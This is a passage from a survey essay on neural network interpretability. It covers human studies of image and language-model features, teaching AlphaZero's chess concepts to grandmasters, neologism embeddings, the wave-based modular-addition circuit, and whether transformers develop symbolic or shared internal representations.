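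Denamganaï measured how much the descriptions help a reader who has no such check. The reader, usually another language model, had to pick the true account of a conversation from a set of similar false ones. On a scale where 0% means no better than reading an unrelated description and 100% means a perfect ranking, a language model scored 12% using descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations and about 25% using those of Gemma-3-12B's. When given the conversation itself, it scored 92% to 100%. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from.

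A second test, closer to the purpose of interpretability, examined whether readers could tell from the descriptions when a hint had caused a model's answer, which could not be determined from the conversation. The models answered multiple-choice questions, some with hints, and Denamganaï checked each hint's effect by rerunning the question without it. A linear probe could detect whether the hint had caused the answer from either model's activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers could learn little about its effect from them.

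## Do people understand the features and concepts taken from networks?

Language models did most of the judging in the tests of labels and descriptions above. Experiments with human judges are rarer, and most are on image classifiers, because people can often see within seconds what a set of pictures has in common.

### Single units and learned directions

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) traces the usual task for testing whether people understand a unit to a 2021 study by Borowski and colleagues. Participants see pictures that strongly activate the unit and others that barely activate it. They then choose which of two new pictures also activates it strongly, so they would be right half the time by guessing. Borowski and colleagues found that photographs helped people more than synthetic images designed to activate the unit. Zimmermann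 and colleagues later asked people to predict how covering part of a picture would change a unit's activation, and found that synthetic images had little advantage over photographs. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine networks and concluded that larger networks were no easier to understand.

These trials tested single units, which often respond to several unrelated things. Colin and colleagues recruited 481 people online for three experiments to test whether people do better with directions from a learned dictionary. Each person saw either single units or dictionary directions, in 40 trials with nine pictures on each side. The first two experiments used 80 units from the classifier ResNet50, and the third used 80 from another classifier, VGG16.

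For each unit, the researchers took the 300 pictures that activated it most and learned a dictionary of ten directions from the layer's activations. Their method resembles a sparse autoencoder but allows no negative numbers. They then used the direction that was most often the strongest in those pictures.

In the second experiment, Colin and colleagues took both sets of pictures from similar categories where they could. Otherwise, if the weakly activating pictures showed monkeys and one of the new pictures did too, a participant could choose the other new picture without knowing what the unit responds to.

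| Experiment | Correct with single units | Correct with dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did better with the dictionary each time, by four to nine percentage points, and the advantage was larger in deeper layers. In an earlier version of the paper, the third experiment added synthetic images to the ResNet50 photographs and had a similar result (80.0% against 74.1%).

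The evidence is weaker on whether the network relies more on the features people find easier to understand. The paper's earlier version measured how much the network's score for its answer fell when the researchers blocked a feature. It reported that the network relied significantly more on dictionary directions than on single units, except in the earliest group of layers. The 2026 revision instead estimated how sensitive the answer was to each feature, and found no difference between directions and units in ResNet50 and only a slight one in VGG16. Both versions compare these two groups of features, so they cannot show whether the more important features within a group are easier to understand.

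Colin and colleagues originally called the task a "loose proxy" for interpretability. A person who groups pictures correctly may not be able to explain why they belong together.

### Pointing to a feature and describing it

The loophole affects scores even when the pictures people learn from carry little or no information about the unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the older task but replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of each unit's activation range. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet50 and 53.6% for another network, ViT-B32.

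In the 2023 trials, people scored 83% on ResNet50 and 80% on ViT-B32. The new baselines reverse that order, because the ResNet50 score is 23 points above its baseline and the ViT-B32 score is about 27 points above its own.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two pictures with two tasks. Participants saw nine pictures that activated a feature, heatmaps showing where it was active, and a synthetic image. Some participants then clicked on the part of a new picture where they expected the feature to be active. Others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six image models, and the analysis covered 377 people.

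Some features were easy to point to but hard to describe, and others were the reverse. But models whose features were easier to point to also tended to have features that were easier to describe. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, people scored 86 at pointing to features from the larger of two models trained on labelled pictures, and 71 to 80 for four general-purpose models of similar size trained without category labels. Descriptions also fitted the pictures less well for the general-purpose models.

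People's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose model, even though its features scored lowest for pointing and people's descriptions of them agreed least. An interpretability tool could therefore give misleading results if it relies only on users' judgments of whether an explanation makes sense.

Features confined to a small part of the picture were easier to understand. Colin and colleagues also concluded that a model's capability does not predict its interpretability, but they tested only six models, too few to establish this. For example, the correlation between models' accuracy at dividing a picture into objects and how well people's descriptions fitted was strong (−0.77), but not statistically significant with so few models.

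### Features of language models

Human studies of language-model features have been much smaller. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts studied features that a sparse autoencoder found in a system for retrieving medical texts. They read a description of each feature and judged whether a passage would activate it. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages, and all three errors were missed activations. However, the researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 with the best interpretability scores, so typical descriptions are probably less useful.

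*C²R* (2026) reports that three people made predictions for 30 features of Gemma-2-2B and agreed with a language model, GPT-5-mini, 97.3% of the time. This agreement supports using language models as substitutes for human judges. It is weaker evidence of whether people understood the features, because a bad description could mislead a person and a language model in the same way.

These tests depend on descriptions. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) argues that a person can understand a feature without one. It counts a feature as interpretable if a person intuitively grasps its meaning and can use that understanding to tell which texts activate it. On this view, people might also be able to learn a concept that nobody has named.

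### Teaching chess concepts from AlphaZero

Chess is a good place to look for such concepts because programs play it better than people. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers. The deeper layers may use unfamiliar concepts, or they may hold familiar ones in a form the test did not detect.

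In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero and teach them to people. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that combines a neural network with search, learned chess without studying human games.

The researchers started from positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, since these probably involve something it learned late in training. In each position, the search prefers one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations along these lines and looked for a direction *v* that satisfies

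v · (activations on the preferred line) ≥ v · (activations on the rejected line)

at every step. They favoured directions with few nonzero entries. If AlphaZero chose a line because it avoids something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. They then collected other positions that satisfied the same conditions, to serve as examples of the concept.

Most of the directions found this way were not useful for teaching, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters:

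- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. To pass, a concept had to help this student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** They tried to reconstruct each direction from patterns in the network's activations, using either AlphaZero's games or human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1% of those remaining.

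Fewer than 2% of candidate concepts passed both filters. A concept that passes the novelty filter fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but a human player may already have thought of it.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then studied three or four concepts each. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or verbal explanation for any concept. The table shows how often they found AlphaZero's move.

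| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because if each concept counts as one observation, results with this average, three zeros and two losses must have a standard error of at least 0.3. Schut and colleagues regard the study only as a proof of concept.

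The bigger problem is that the study had no comparison group of players who studied other positions. The grandmasters may have improved through practice, or because they learned to expect strange moves from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues think such priming is less likely in elite players, who routinely look for unobvious ideas. But in their own student network experiment, networks trained on examples of one concept also improved on random positions, and by more than networks trained on random positions did. The examples may therefore teach something general as well as the concept. A second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves for unrelated concepts would help separate these effects.

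It can be hard to say what the players learned from a concept. In a puzzle for one concept, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first played it to g5, which provoked Black to advance a pawn to h6, then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad exchange, and still have the better position. Without the pawn on h6, White would have been losing.

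In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move and later sacrificed a pawn near its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends, often by improving the position of the pieces. They admit that this description may be incomplete and that it is unclear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. Even so, the grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterward.

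If the gain came from the concept, the grandmaster had learned to predict some of AlphaZero's moves without a name for the idea behind them. This is close to Michie's ultra-strong criterion, though AlphaZero supplied examples rather than a symbolic rule. People in the trials with logic programs could read the rule they were learning, whereas the grandmasters had to work out what the examples had in common. They were among the best people in the world at doing this, so beginners might learn much less from the same puzzles.

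### New words for a model's concepts

Researchers can give a concept a new name instead of looking for an existing one. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add a made-up word to a language model's vocabulary and train only that word's embedding.

To create a word for "answered in a single sentence", researchers collected questions with one-sentence answers and added the request "Give me a ~concept answer" to each question. The embedding of ~concept started as a copy of an unrelated word's embedding, and training adjusted it until the request made one-sentence answers likely. Gemma-3-4B, the small Google model they used, normally averaged 42.9 sentences per answer to these questions. With the new word, its answers were almost as short as the training examples, which averaged 1.2 sentences.

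Hewitt and colleagues then asked the model for synonyms of the new word. In an informal early experiment, its suggestions included "lack". They tested this apparent mistake by asking for "a lack answer" in place of the made-up word. The average response fell to 15.8 sentences, about 65% of the way to the length of the training examples. When asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, Gemma listed the main ingredients and added "Repeat." The median response from a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, also fell, from 37 sentences to 4.

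Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it affects models in a way that people would not expect from its English meaning. But anyone who is told that "lack" makes these models brief can predict how they will respond to it. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, argues that "lack" describes the learned concept better than "single-sentence" does, because it also captures the terse tone.

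In the main experiments, Hewitt and colleagues trained words for seven concepts. They asked Gemma for synonyms of each word and gave it a questionnaire about the word. A stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, turned the questionnaire answers into a longer description. The table shows how far the word, this description and the best single synonym each moved Gemma's answers from its usual behaviour (0%) towards the training examples (100%).

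| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The long descriptions often worked nearly as well as the words, although nobody had trained the model on descriptions of the concepts. The description for wrong answers, however, told the model to be confused or unhelpful, and often to reply with a random word or string of characters. Such replies are certainly wrong, so the description scored 127%. A person who relied on it would expect gibberish, whereas the word stood for incorrect answers in general. The test compares behaviour only on the measure the researchers chose, which here was how wrong the answers were.

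Some synonyms may also reflect the word from which an embedding's training started. The embedding for short answers started from "accurate", and the model's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The embedding for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". None of these synonyms describes its concept, yet "precise" moved answers almost halfway towards the short ones.

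All seven concepts have ordinary human descriptions, so people can check what the model wrote about them. Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word for a less familiar kind of answer, one to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when asked with the new word, compared with 28% when given five examples instead. Many of these answers were short, but Gemma did not rely on brevity alone. When it was asked for answers that were both probable and full of numbers, only 4% were short. A person can use the word to request this property, but would still need Gemini's probabilities to check whether an answer has it.

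## Do neural networks develop rules of their own?

Readers can learn what a network has detected from a named feature, but they need something closer to a rule to understand what the network does with that feature. Nobody writes rules into a neural network, but researchers have taken small trained networks apart and found procedures exact enough to write down. One of the best understood is a method for adding numbers using waves.

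### Addition on a circle

On a 12-hour clock, eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Each number entered the network as an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input showed that 8 comes after 7.

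The trained network places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles. To add *a* and *b* modulo *p*, it works in three steps:

- The embedding turns *a* into cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), and does the same for *b*. The frequency *k* is the number of times the numbers go round the circle.
- The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of 2πk(a + b)/p, using identities from school trigonometry.
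- The output layer gives every possible answer *c* the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, as it is for the right answer. On the clock, with *p* = 12, *k* = 1, *a* = 7 and *b* = 8, the answer *c* = 3 scores cos(2π × 12/12) = 1. The answer 4 scores cos(2π × 11/12), or about 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

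With 113 numbers on the circle, a single wave would give the right answer a score less than 0.002 higher than its neighbours. The network gets a larger gap by adding up five waves, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. All five peak at the right answer but take different values elsewhere. If they have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

This method is short and exact, but it is very different from how people add, and the network's answers alone would have given no reason to suspect it. Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network used this method by altering parts of the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the predictions much worse, while removing everything except the five reduced the network's error by 70%. Replacing 433 of the 512 MLP units with wave formulas did not change accuracy.

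Knowing that the network adds correctly is enough to predict its answers, but the wave account also explains how it learned to do so. Early in training, the network memorised its examples and failed on all other pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies and found that the waves had been growing since about pass 1,400, so the rule was visible inside the network long before it showed in the answers. But they knew which frequencies to track only because they had already analysed the finished network, which took a lot of manual work.

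### One task, several methods

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how simple units produce these waves. In the two-layer networks studied, each unit carries a single frequency and gives a noisy signal, but the noise cancels when the network combines the signals of many units. Frequencies compete within each unit during training, and the random starting weights determine which one wins. Two networks trained on the same task can therefore end up using the same formula with different frequencies.

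Networks can also use different formulas. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes two known types, the "clock" and the "pizza". A clock network adds the angles, as above. A pizza network adds the two points as vectors, which gives a point in the direction halfway between them, and later units compute the sum from that point. According to *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the pizza method multiplies the clock's score by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|. This is a weakness because the factor can be zero, as it is for 1 and 7 on a 12-hour clock, where the two points are opposite each other and cancel. A reader who had found the circle could not have predicted this without also knowing how the network combined the points.

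Multiplication modulo 113 looked much harder to read. Earlier studies had found networks using every frequency at once, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the network was equally regular and that the apparent mess came from the analysis. Multiplication becomes addition if each number is written as a power of one fixed number. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Once the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent instead of by size, only a few frequencies remained, and they could see that the network was adding exponents on a circle.

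Waves are an option only if each token always means the same number. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, took this away. Their transformer saw lists of facts such as "kb = i" from small algebraic systems, including clock addition, and the letters stood for different elements in every list. The network could not assign the letters fixed places on a circle. It learned methods that are much easier to put into words:

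- If the same pair has appeared before, copy its answer. Otherwise, copy the answer for the reversed pair.
- If one element leaves others unchanged, as 0 does in addition, answer with the other element.
- Rule out answers that already belong to a different pair with the same first or second element.

On test lists designed for each of these methods, the network was right at least 92% of the time. Its accuracy was only about 60% when it had to chain several facts together. The copying rule was also too crude. In some of the systems, *xy* and *yx* have different answers, but the attention head responsible for copying nearly always promoted the answer it had found, even when that answer was wrong.

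### Three stages in a large language model

The ABA/ABB word puzzle also forces a network to work with relations, because its words are arbitrary. Yang and colleagues gave Llama3-70B two complete examples and an unfinished third, all made of random words, and it completed 95% of them correctly. They traced the answers to three groups of attention heads:

- In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" connect the third word of each example to the earlier word it matches. They pass on the position of the match, which shows whether the third word plays role A or role B.
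- In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use the roles in the two complete examples to predict which role comes next.
- In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the word that has this role in the unfinished example and output it.

The main evidence comes from copying activations between prompts. "Cat dog cat" and "dog cat cat" both end in "cat", but it plays role A in the first and role B in the second. If copying a head's output from one prompt to the other makes the model follow the other pattern, the output must carry the role, because the word is the same. Yang and colleagues found this effect in the first two groups of heads. To find heads that carry the word itself, they kept the pattern the same and swapped the two words of the unfinished example, and they found an effect in the third group.

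They also disabled the heads, starting with those that had the largest effects. The probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero for each of the three groups. When they instead disabled the least relevant heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of the model's heads to do as much damage. The copying experiments used only 20 prompts, all of which the model had solved, so the results explain the model's successes better than its mistakes.

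Unlike in a written rule about A and B, the roles were not completely separate from the words. The outputs of the first two groups were similar mainly when the roles matched, but they were also somewhat similar when the words matched. Yang and colleagues suggest that this dependence on the words may help explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

### What makes a network learn the pattern

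Llama's training data is too large and mixed to show why these heads developed. Li and Webb trained networks from scratch so they could vary the data. They measured the flip rate, the share of puzzles in which swapping the internal signals for ABA and ABB makes the network give the other pattern's answer. A high flip rate means the network has a reusable internal variable for the pattern.

| Training data | Flip rate |
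|---|---|
| 200 different examples | near 0% |
| 100,000 or more different examples | 100% |
| Vocabulary of 50 words, two patterns | 0% |
| Vocabulary of 100 words, two patterns | 5% |
| Vocabulary of 100 words, ten patterns | 95% |
| Vocabulary of 500 or more words, two patterns | close to 100% |

The networks trained on 200 examples had no such variable, which is unsurprising because they could not solve new puzzles. The networks with a vocabulary of 100 words are more interesting because they did solve new puzzles. Li and Webb think these networks first relied on statistics about individual words. Adding patterns seems to have made this shortcut less useful. However, the ten patterns were also longer, such as ABCBA, so the number of patterns was not the only change.

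Neural networks can rely on shortcuts that fail when the data changes. Li and Webb tested networks trained on words that each appeared in only one role. When they reversed the roles, the networks with a small vocabulary failed, but those with a large vocabulary still answered correctly.

With longer training, networks with small vocabularies also developed a high flip rate, though only long after their answers had become correct. With 50 words, a smaller network had a higher flip rate than a larger one. The standard transformer, which has about 86 million parameters, had a flip rate of 0% when it first solved the task. A transformer with half a million parameters took longer to solve it, but its flip rate was already 96% at that point. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller network lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut.

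The type of network mattered much less. The plain network had succeeded without attention. When Li and Webb altered the transformer's design in three ways, the flip rate was 100% in two versions and averaged about 90% in the third. The flip rate was also high in a second task, in which the network reads "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and has to answer "tall".

However, a flip rate shows only that a network has a variable that can be swapped, not how the network uses it. Li and Webb's standard transformer had symbol abstraction heads like Llama's but lacked the other two groups. Instead, it stored the two words of the unfinished example in separate parts of the running vector, one for each role. Over several layers, it then rotated the vector by an amount that depended on the pattern, until the correct word was in the part that the output layer reads. Someone who assumed that this network used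 Llama's three stages would predict its answers correctly but be wrong about how it computes them.

### Predicting which rule a network has learned

Two networks can agree on all familiar cases and still have learned different rules. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted the training data equally well:

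- The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones.
- The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, there are never more closing parentheses than opening ones.

Every string in the training data satisfied both the counting rule and the nesting rule, like "(())", or neither. All the networks learned to classify such strings with at least 99% accuracy. Li and colleagues then tested them on strings like "())(", which the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects. Sixty-six networks accepted every test string, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them. Most of the others were in between. Eighteen simply accepted strings that began with an opening parenthesis, although they could not have classified strings like those in training this way.

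The researchers wanted to predict these differences from the networks' behaviour on familiar strings alone. They looked for attention heads that, at the end of a string, consistently distinguished positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Only the nesting rule needs this information. Among networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the test strings. But about a third of the networks that rejected most test strings had no such head.

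On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attention patterns scored 0.85 at identifying nesting networks that the researchers had set aside. Training settings, such as the number of layers, were a simpler predictor and scored 0.95 without anyone looking inside the networks. But when the researchers tested combinations of settings that were not used to build the predictor, the settings scored only 0.54 and the attention patterns 0.73. Looking inside the networks was therefore most useful when there was no record of how similar networks had behaved.

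Li and colleagues tested whether these heads carried out the nesting rule by making every head spread its attention evenly. Networks with one type of head then rejected fewer badly nested strings, as expected. Networks with the other, more common type rejected more of them. This type predicted the nesting rule but interfered with it. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, so testing only those strings would have missed both effects.

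Li and colleagues found a similar result in 79 networks that turned sentences such as "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into questions. A network that has learned the grammatical rule moves "does" to the front, while one that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Heads that drew strongly on the main verb's auxiliary in familiar sentences predicted which networks would follow the grammatical rule, but disabling those heads changed almost nothing.

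In these results, the attention patterns let people predict a network's behaviour on new data, but they would be a poor guide to repairing it. The prediction depended on having many networks with known behaviour. With only one network, a researcher could have guessed what the pattern meant but could not have known how far to trust the guess.

### A rule that changes from game to game

In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a network that has to work out which rule is in force. In their game, a player sorts nine objects into four buckets. One of two hidden rules applies, and the player learns only whether each move is accepted.

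| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The rules assign each shape to different buckets, so one move is enough to tell them apart. In the games that Tan and colleagues show, the transformer first acted as if rule 2 applied. In one game it put a triangle in bucket 2, and after the game rejected the move, it put the triangle in bucket 3 and continued with rule 1. The weights did not change during these games, so the transformer must have used the record of earlier moves.

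Tan and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to look for features behind this strategy. One feature was active at the start of games when the network put a circle in bucket 1, which tests rule 2 and so succeeds about half the time. Another was active when the network put a square in bucket 2, which is correct only under rule 1.

The network behaves as if it tries rule 2 and switches to rule 1 if the first move fails. There is less evidence that it represents this procedure internally. Most of the measured features concerned the shape or bucket of the chosen move, which anyone watching the game can see, and the researchers had trained the autoencoder partly to predict the network's moves. The features selected for a bucket were also imprecise as a group. When any of them was active, the network had chosen that bucket only 51% of the time on average. Tan and colleagues did not change a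 feature to see whether the network would switch rules, as Li and Webb did with the word puzzle.

### How symbolic are these mechanisms?

Researchers often call mechanisms like Llama's "symbolic", but they disagree about what the word means. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) takes two requirements from a well-known critique of neural networks by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. A symbol system must build its representations from reusable parts, and its operations must respond to how those parts fit together. If such a system can represent "cats chase dogs", it can also represent "dogs chase cats", and it treats the two differently.

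If a network represented a sentence by adding up one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same total. This is the same binding problem that arises with coloured shapes. One solution is to give each role a vector too, and multiply every number in a word's vector by every number in its role's vector. For example, "cats" could be (1, 2), "dogs" (3, 1), the subject role (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Without the verb, the products for "cats chase dogs" add up to a grid with (1, 2) in its first column and (3, 1) in its second. For "dogs chase cats", the columns are swapped.

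McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks use codes of this kind. They fitted a formula, which combines words and roles, to the vectors of several small networks and seven language models. When they replaced the networks' vectors with the formula's, behaviour changed little. The formula also usually worked for combinations left out of the fitting, such as a familiar word in a role it had not filled before. This suggests that most of the networks build such combinations from parts rather than storing each one separately.

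McCoy and colleagues could also edit the parts of a model's internal representation. After they changed the role of "clever" in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the language model GPT-OSS-20b behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Their edits to this model had an average success rate of about 90%. They conclude that such networks come close to being symbol systems but are not fully so.

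The remaining 10% matters because a written rule applies in the same way to every case that meets its conditions. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, point out that misspellings or a change of tone can still lead language models to respond unsafely to dangerous requests. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* argues that neural networks still lack people's systematic abilities. Griffiths and colleagues reply that people are not perfectly systematic either, since their knowledge of the world also affects how they judge whether an argument is logically valid. This is a good reply to the question of whether networks resemble people, but it does not help someone who wants to rely on a rule found inside a network, because that person needs to know when the rule will fail.

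Written rules are also easier to find and change. A programmer could alter one of MYCIN's conditions by editing a line. In GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues could usually replace a word by changing only the vector at that word's position. Moving a word to another role worked much less well unless they also changed the vectors of many other words, because information about structure was spread across the sentence.

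The modular addition network's formula is more exact than anything found in Llama, but the network works with continuous angles and has no parts that stand for roles. A network can therefore follow a precise rule without being symbolic in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense.

In all the experiments with small networks, the training data or the feedback came from a rule that people had already written down, so researchers knew what a correct answer was and could guess which variables to look for. Griffiths and colleagues make a related point about language models, which learn from language and computer code, which both have symbolic structure. They argue that symbols describe the problem these networks have to solve, while the networks' own computations only approximate the symbolic solution.

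## Why might a complex system develop an internal language that can be taught?

If a hundred unknown programs are all written in the same unfamiliar language, you can learn the language once and then read every program. But understanding one program helps little with the next if a random process assembled each of them separately. People who study neural networks often have to start again with each network, since even two networks that learned modular addition can use different methods.

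Large networks would be easier to interpret if they tended to develop an internal language, a set of representations whose parts keep the same meaning and combine in regular ways. Some AI safety researchers expect this because the parts of a network have to exchange information. Research on the evolution of human language suggests two further reasons. A language with regular structure is easier to pass on from a few examples, and it has a shorter description.

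### Parts that exchange messages

The argument from interfaces assumes that a complex system has specialised parts that need each other's results. It also assumes that a message is useful only if it always means the same thing to the part that receives it.

Suppose a customer can supply any material and an artist can make any sculpture. The customer has to tell the artist which sculpture to make, and the artist has to tell the customer which materials to send. If there are only a few possible sculptures, they can number the sculptures, as long as each number always means the same one. With many sculptures, it is easier to describe each one by its parts. If every sculpture shows three people, each with one of ten facial expressions and one of five heights, a numbered list would need 50³ = 125,000 entries. Describing the parts takes only 15 terms and a fixed order for the three people, and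 anyone who learns these can read every message.

If a network contains an interface like this, a researcher who deciphers it can read everything that passes through it. Changing a message should also have predictable effects. A commenter on the argument suggested that one format might spread through a system because, when two parts already exchange messages, it is probably easier for a third part to learn their protocol than for all three to learn a new one.

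A related argument is that, because all the parts of a network change during training, circuits could develop together faster if many other circuits could use each one's output. If only one exactly matched partner could use it, a small change in either would disrupt both. As evidence, some MLP layers that make a transformer more likely to output a particular word represent that word with the same vector that stands for it in the input. This would be surprising if the network used the shortest possible code for its internal states. However, some models use a single table of word vectors for both input and output, so their designers have partly built in this reuse.

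Densely connected layers may not need a narrow interface. Every unit can receive a signal from every unit in the previous layer, so nothing forces the information through a small channel. Only the next layer receives the result, and its weights can adjust to almost any code, including a rotated version of the old one. Each pair of neighbouring layers could therefore have its own code. Even building a network from separate modules guarantees only that the modules can be combined, not that each will specialise, as Jarvis, Klein and colleagues point out in *On the specialization of neural modules*.

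Transformers are a better candidate because all their layers read from and add to the same running vector. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, compare the layers to painters who pass a canvas down a line, each adding a few strokes. To test whether the layers use a common format, the researchers skipped layers or changed their order without retraining the model. In Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, the middle layers still worked fairly well when their input came from a different layer than usual, but the first and last few layers did not.

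The middle layers also seemed to do different work from one another. When Sun and colleagues replaced them with copies of the central layer, performance quickly fell to chance, which was worse than leaving them out. Running them in random order did much less damage, although it reduced performance more on mathematics problems than on common-sense questions. The interface argument predicts roughly this combination of specialised parts and a shared format. But Sun and colleagues note that plain networks have nothing to encourage such a format, so it may result from the shared vector rather than from a general need for parts to work together.

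Experiments on other models also suggest that layers share a format, but they leave some doubt about whether the layers are specialised. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports that removing or swapping middle layers did little harm in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, whereas changing the first layer was catastrophic. *No Free Swap* (2026) reports that most pairs of layers between layers 3 and 12 of GPT-2 Medium could be swapped with little effect on the model's predictions. The suggested explanation is that these layers all perform roughly the same refinement. If so, they are not the specialised parts that the argument needs. However, layers that do different things could also be swapped with little effect if their additions to the vector can come in either order.

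A shared vector can still contain many separate channels. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, looked for them by comparing what each part of a transformer writes with what every later part reads. The measure is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where W is the matrix through which one part writes to the running vector, R is the matrix through which another part reads from it, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two single units, C is 1 if one writes along exactly the direction that the other reads, and 0 if the directions are at right angles. With randomly oriented parts, the average of C² would be one divided by the number of dimensions.

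In seven language models, 70% to 89% of attention head pairs were far from this chance level. Some were strongly aligned, and others overlapped less than they would by chance. The heads also formed groups, and switching off one group removed 94.7% of a model's ability to copy a sequence from earlier in the text. In six models, Wang removed most of this ability by deleting two dimensions of the running vector.

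These narrow channels look like interfaces, but the weights show only which parts could exchange information, not what that information means. *Talking Heads* (2024) traces signals between a few heads to subspaces of one or two dimensions, and these signals were simple enough to interpret and control. The method worked for signals that affect a later head's queries or values, but not for the case involving keys. Neither study shows that different channels share a vocabulary. If each channel has its own, researchers would have to decipher each one separately.

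### Languages that pass from learner to learner

Nobody hears every sentence of a language before speaking it, so each learner has to infer the rest, and the next learner learns from what that person says. Over time, the parts of a language that learners cannot reconstruct from a sample should disappear.

Suppose a language has names for 64 pictures, one for each combination of eight shapes and eight colours, and a new learner hears the names of 32. If the names are unrelated, the learner has to guess the other 32. After five generations of this, only about two of the original 64 names would remain.

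If the language instead has one word for each shape and one for each colour, the learner needs only 16 words. A learner misses the word for "circle" only if all eight circles are among the 32 pictures whose names they did not hear. The chance of this is

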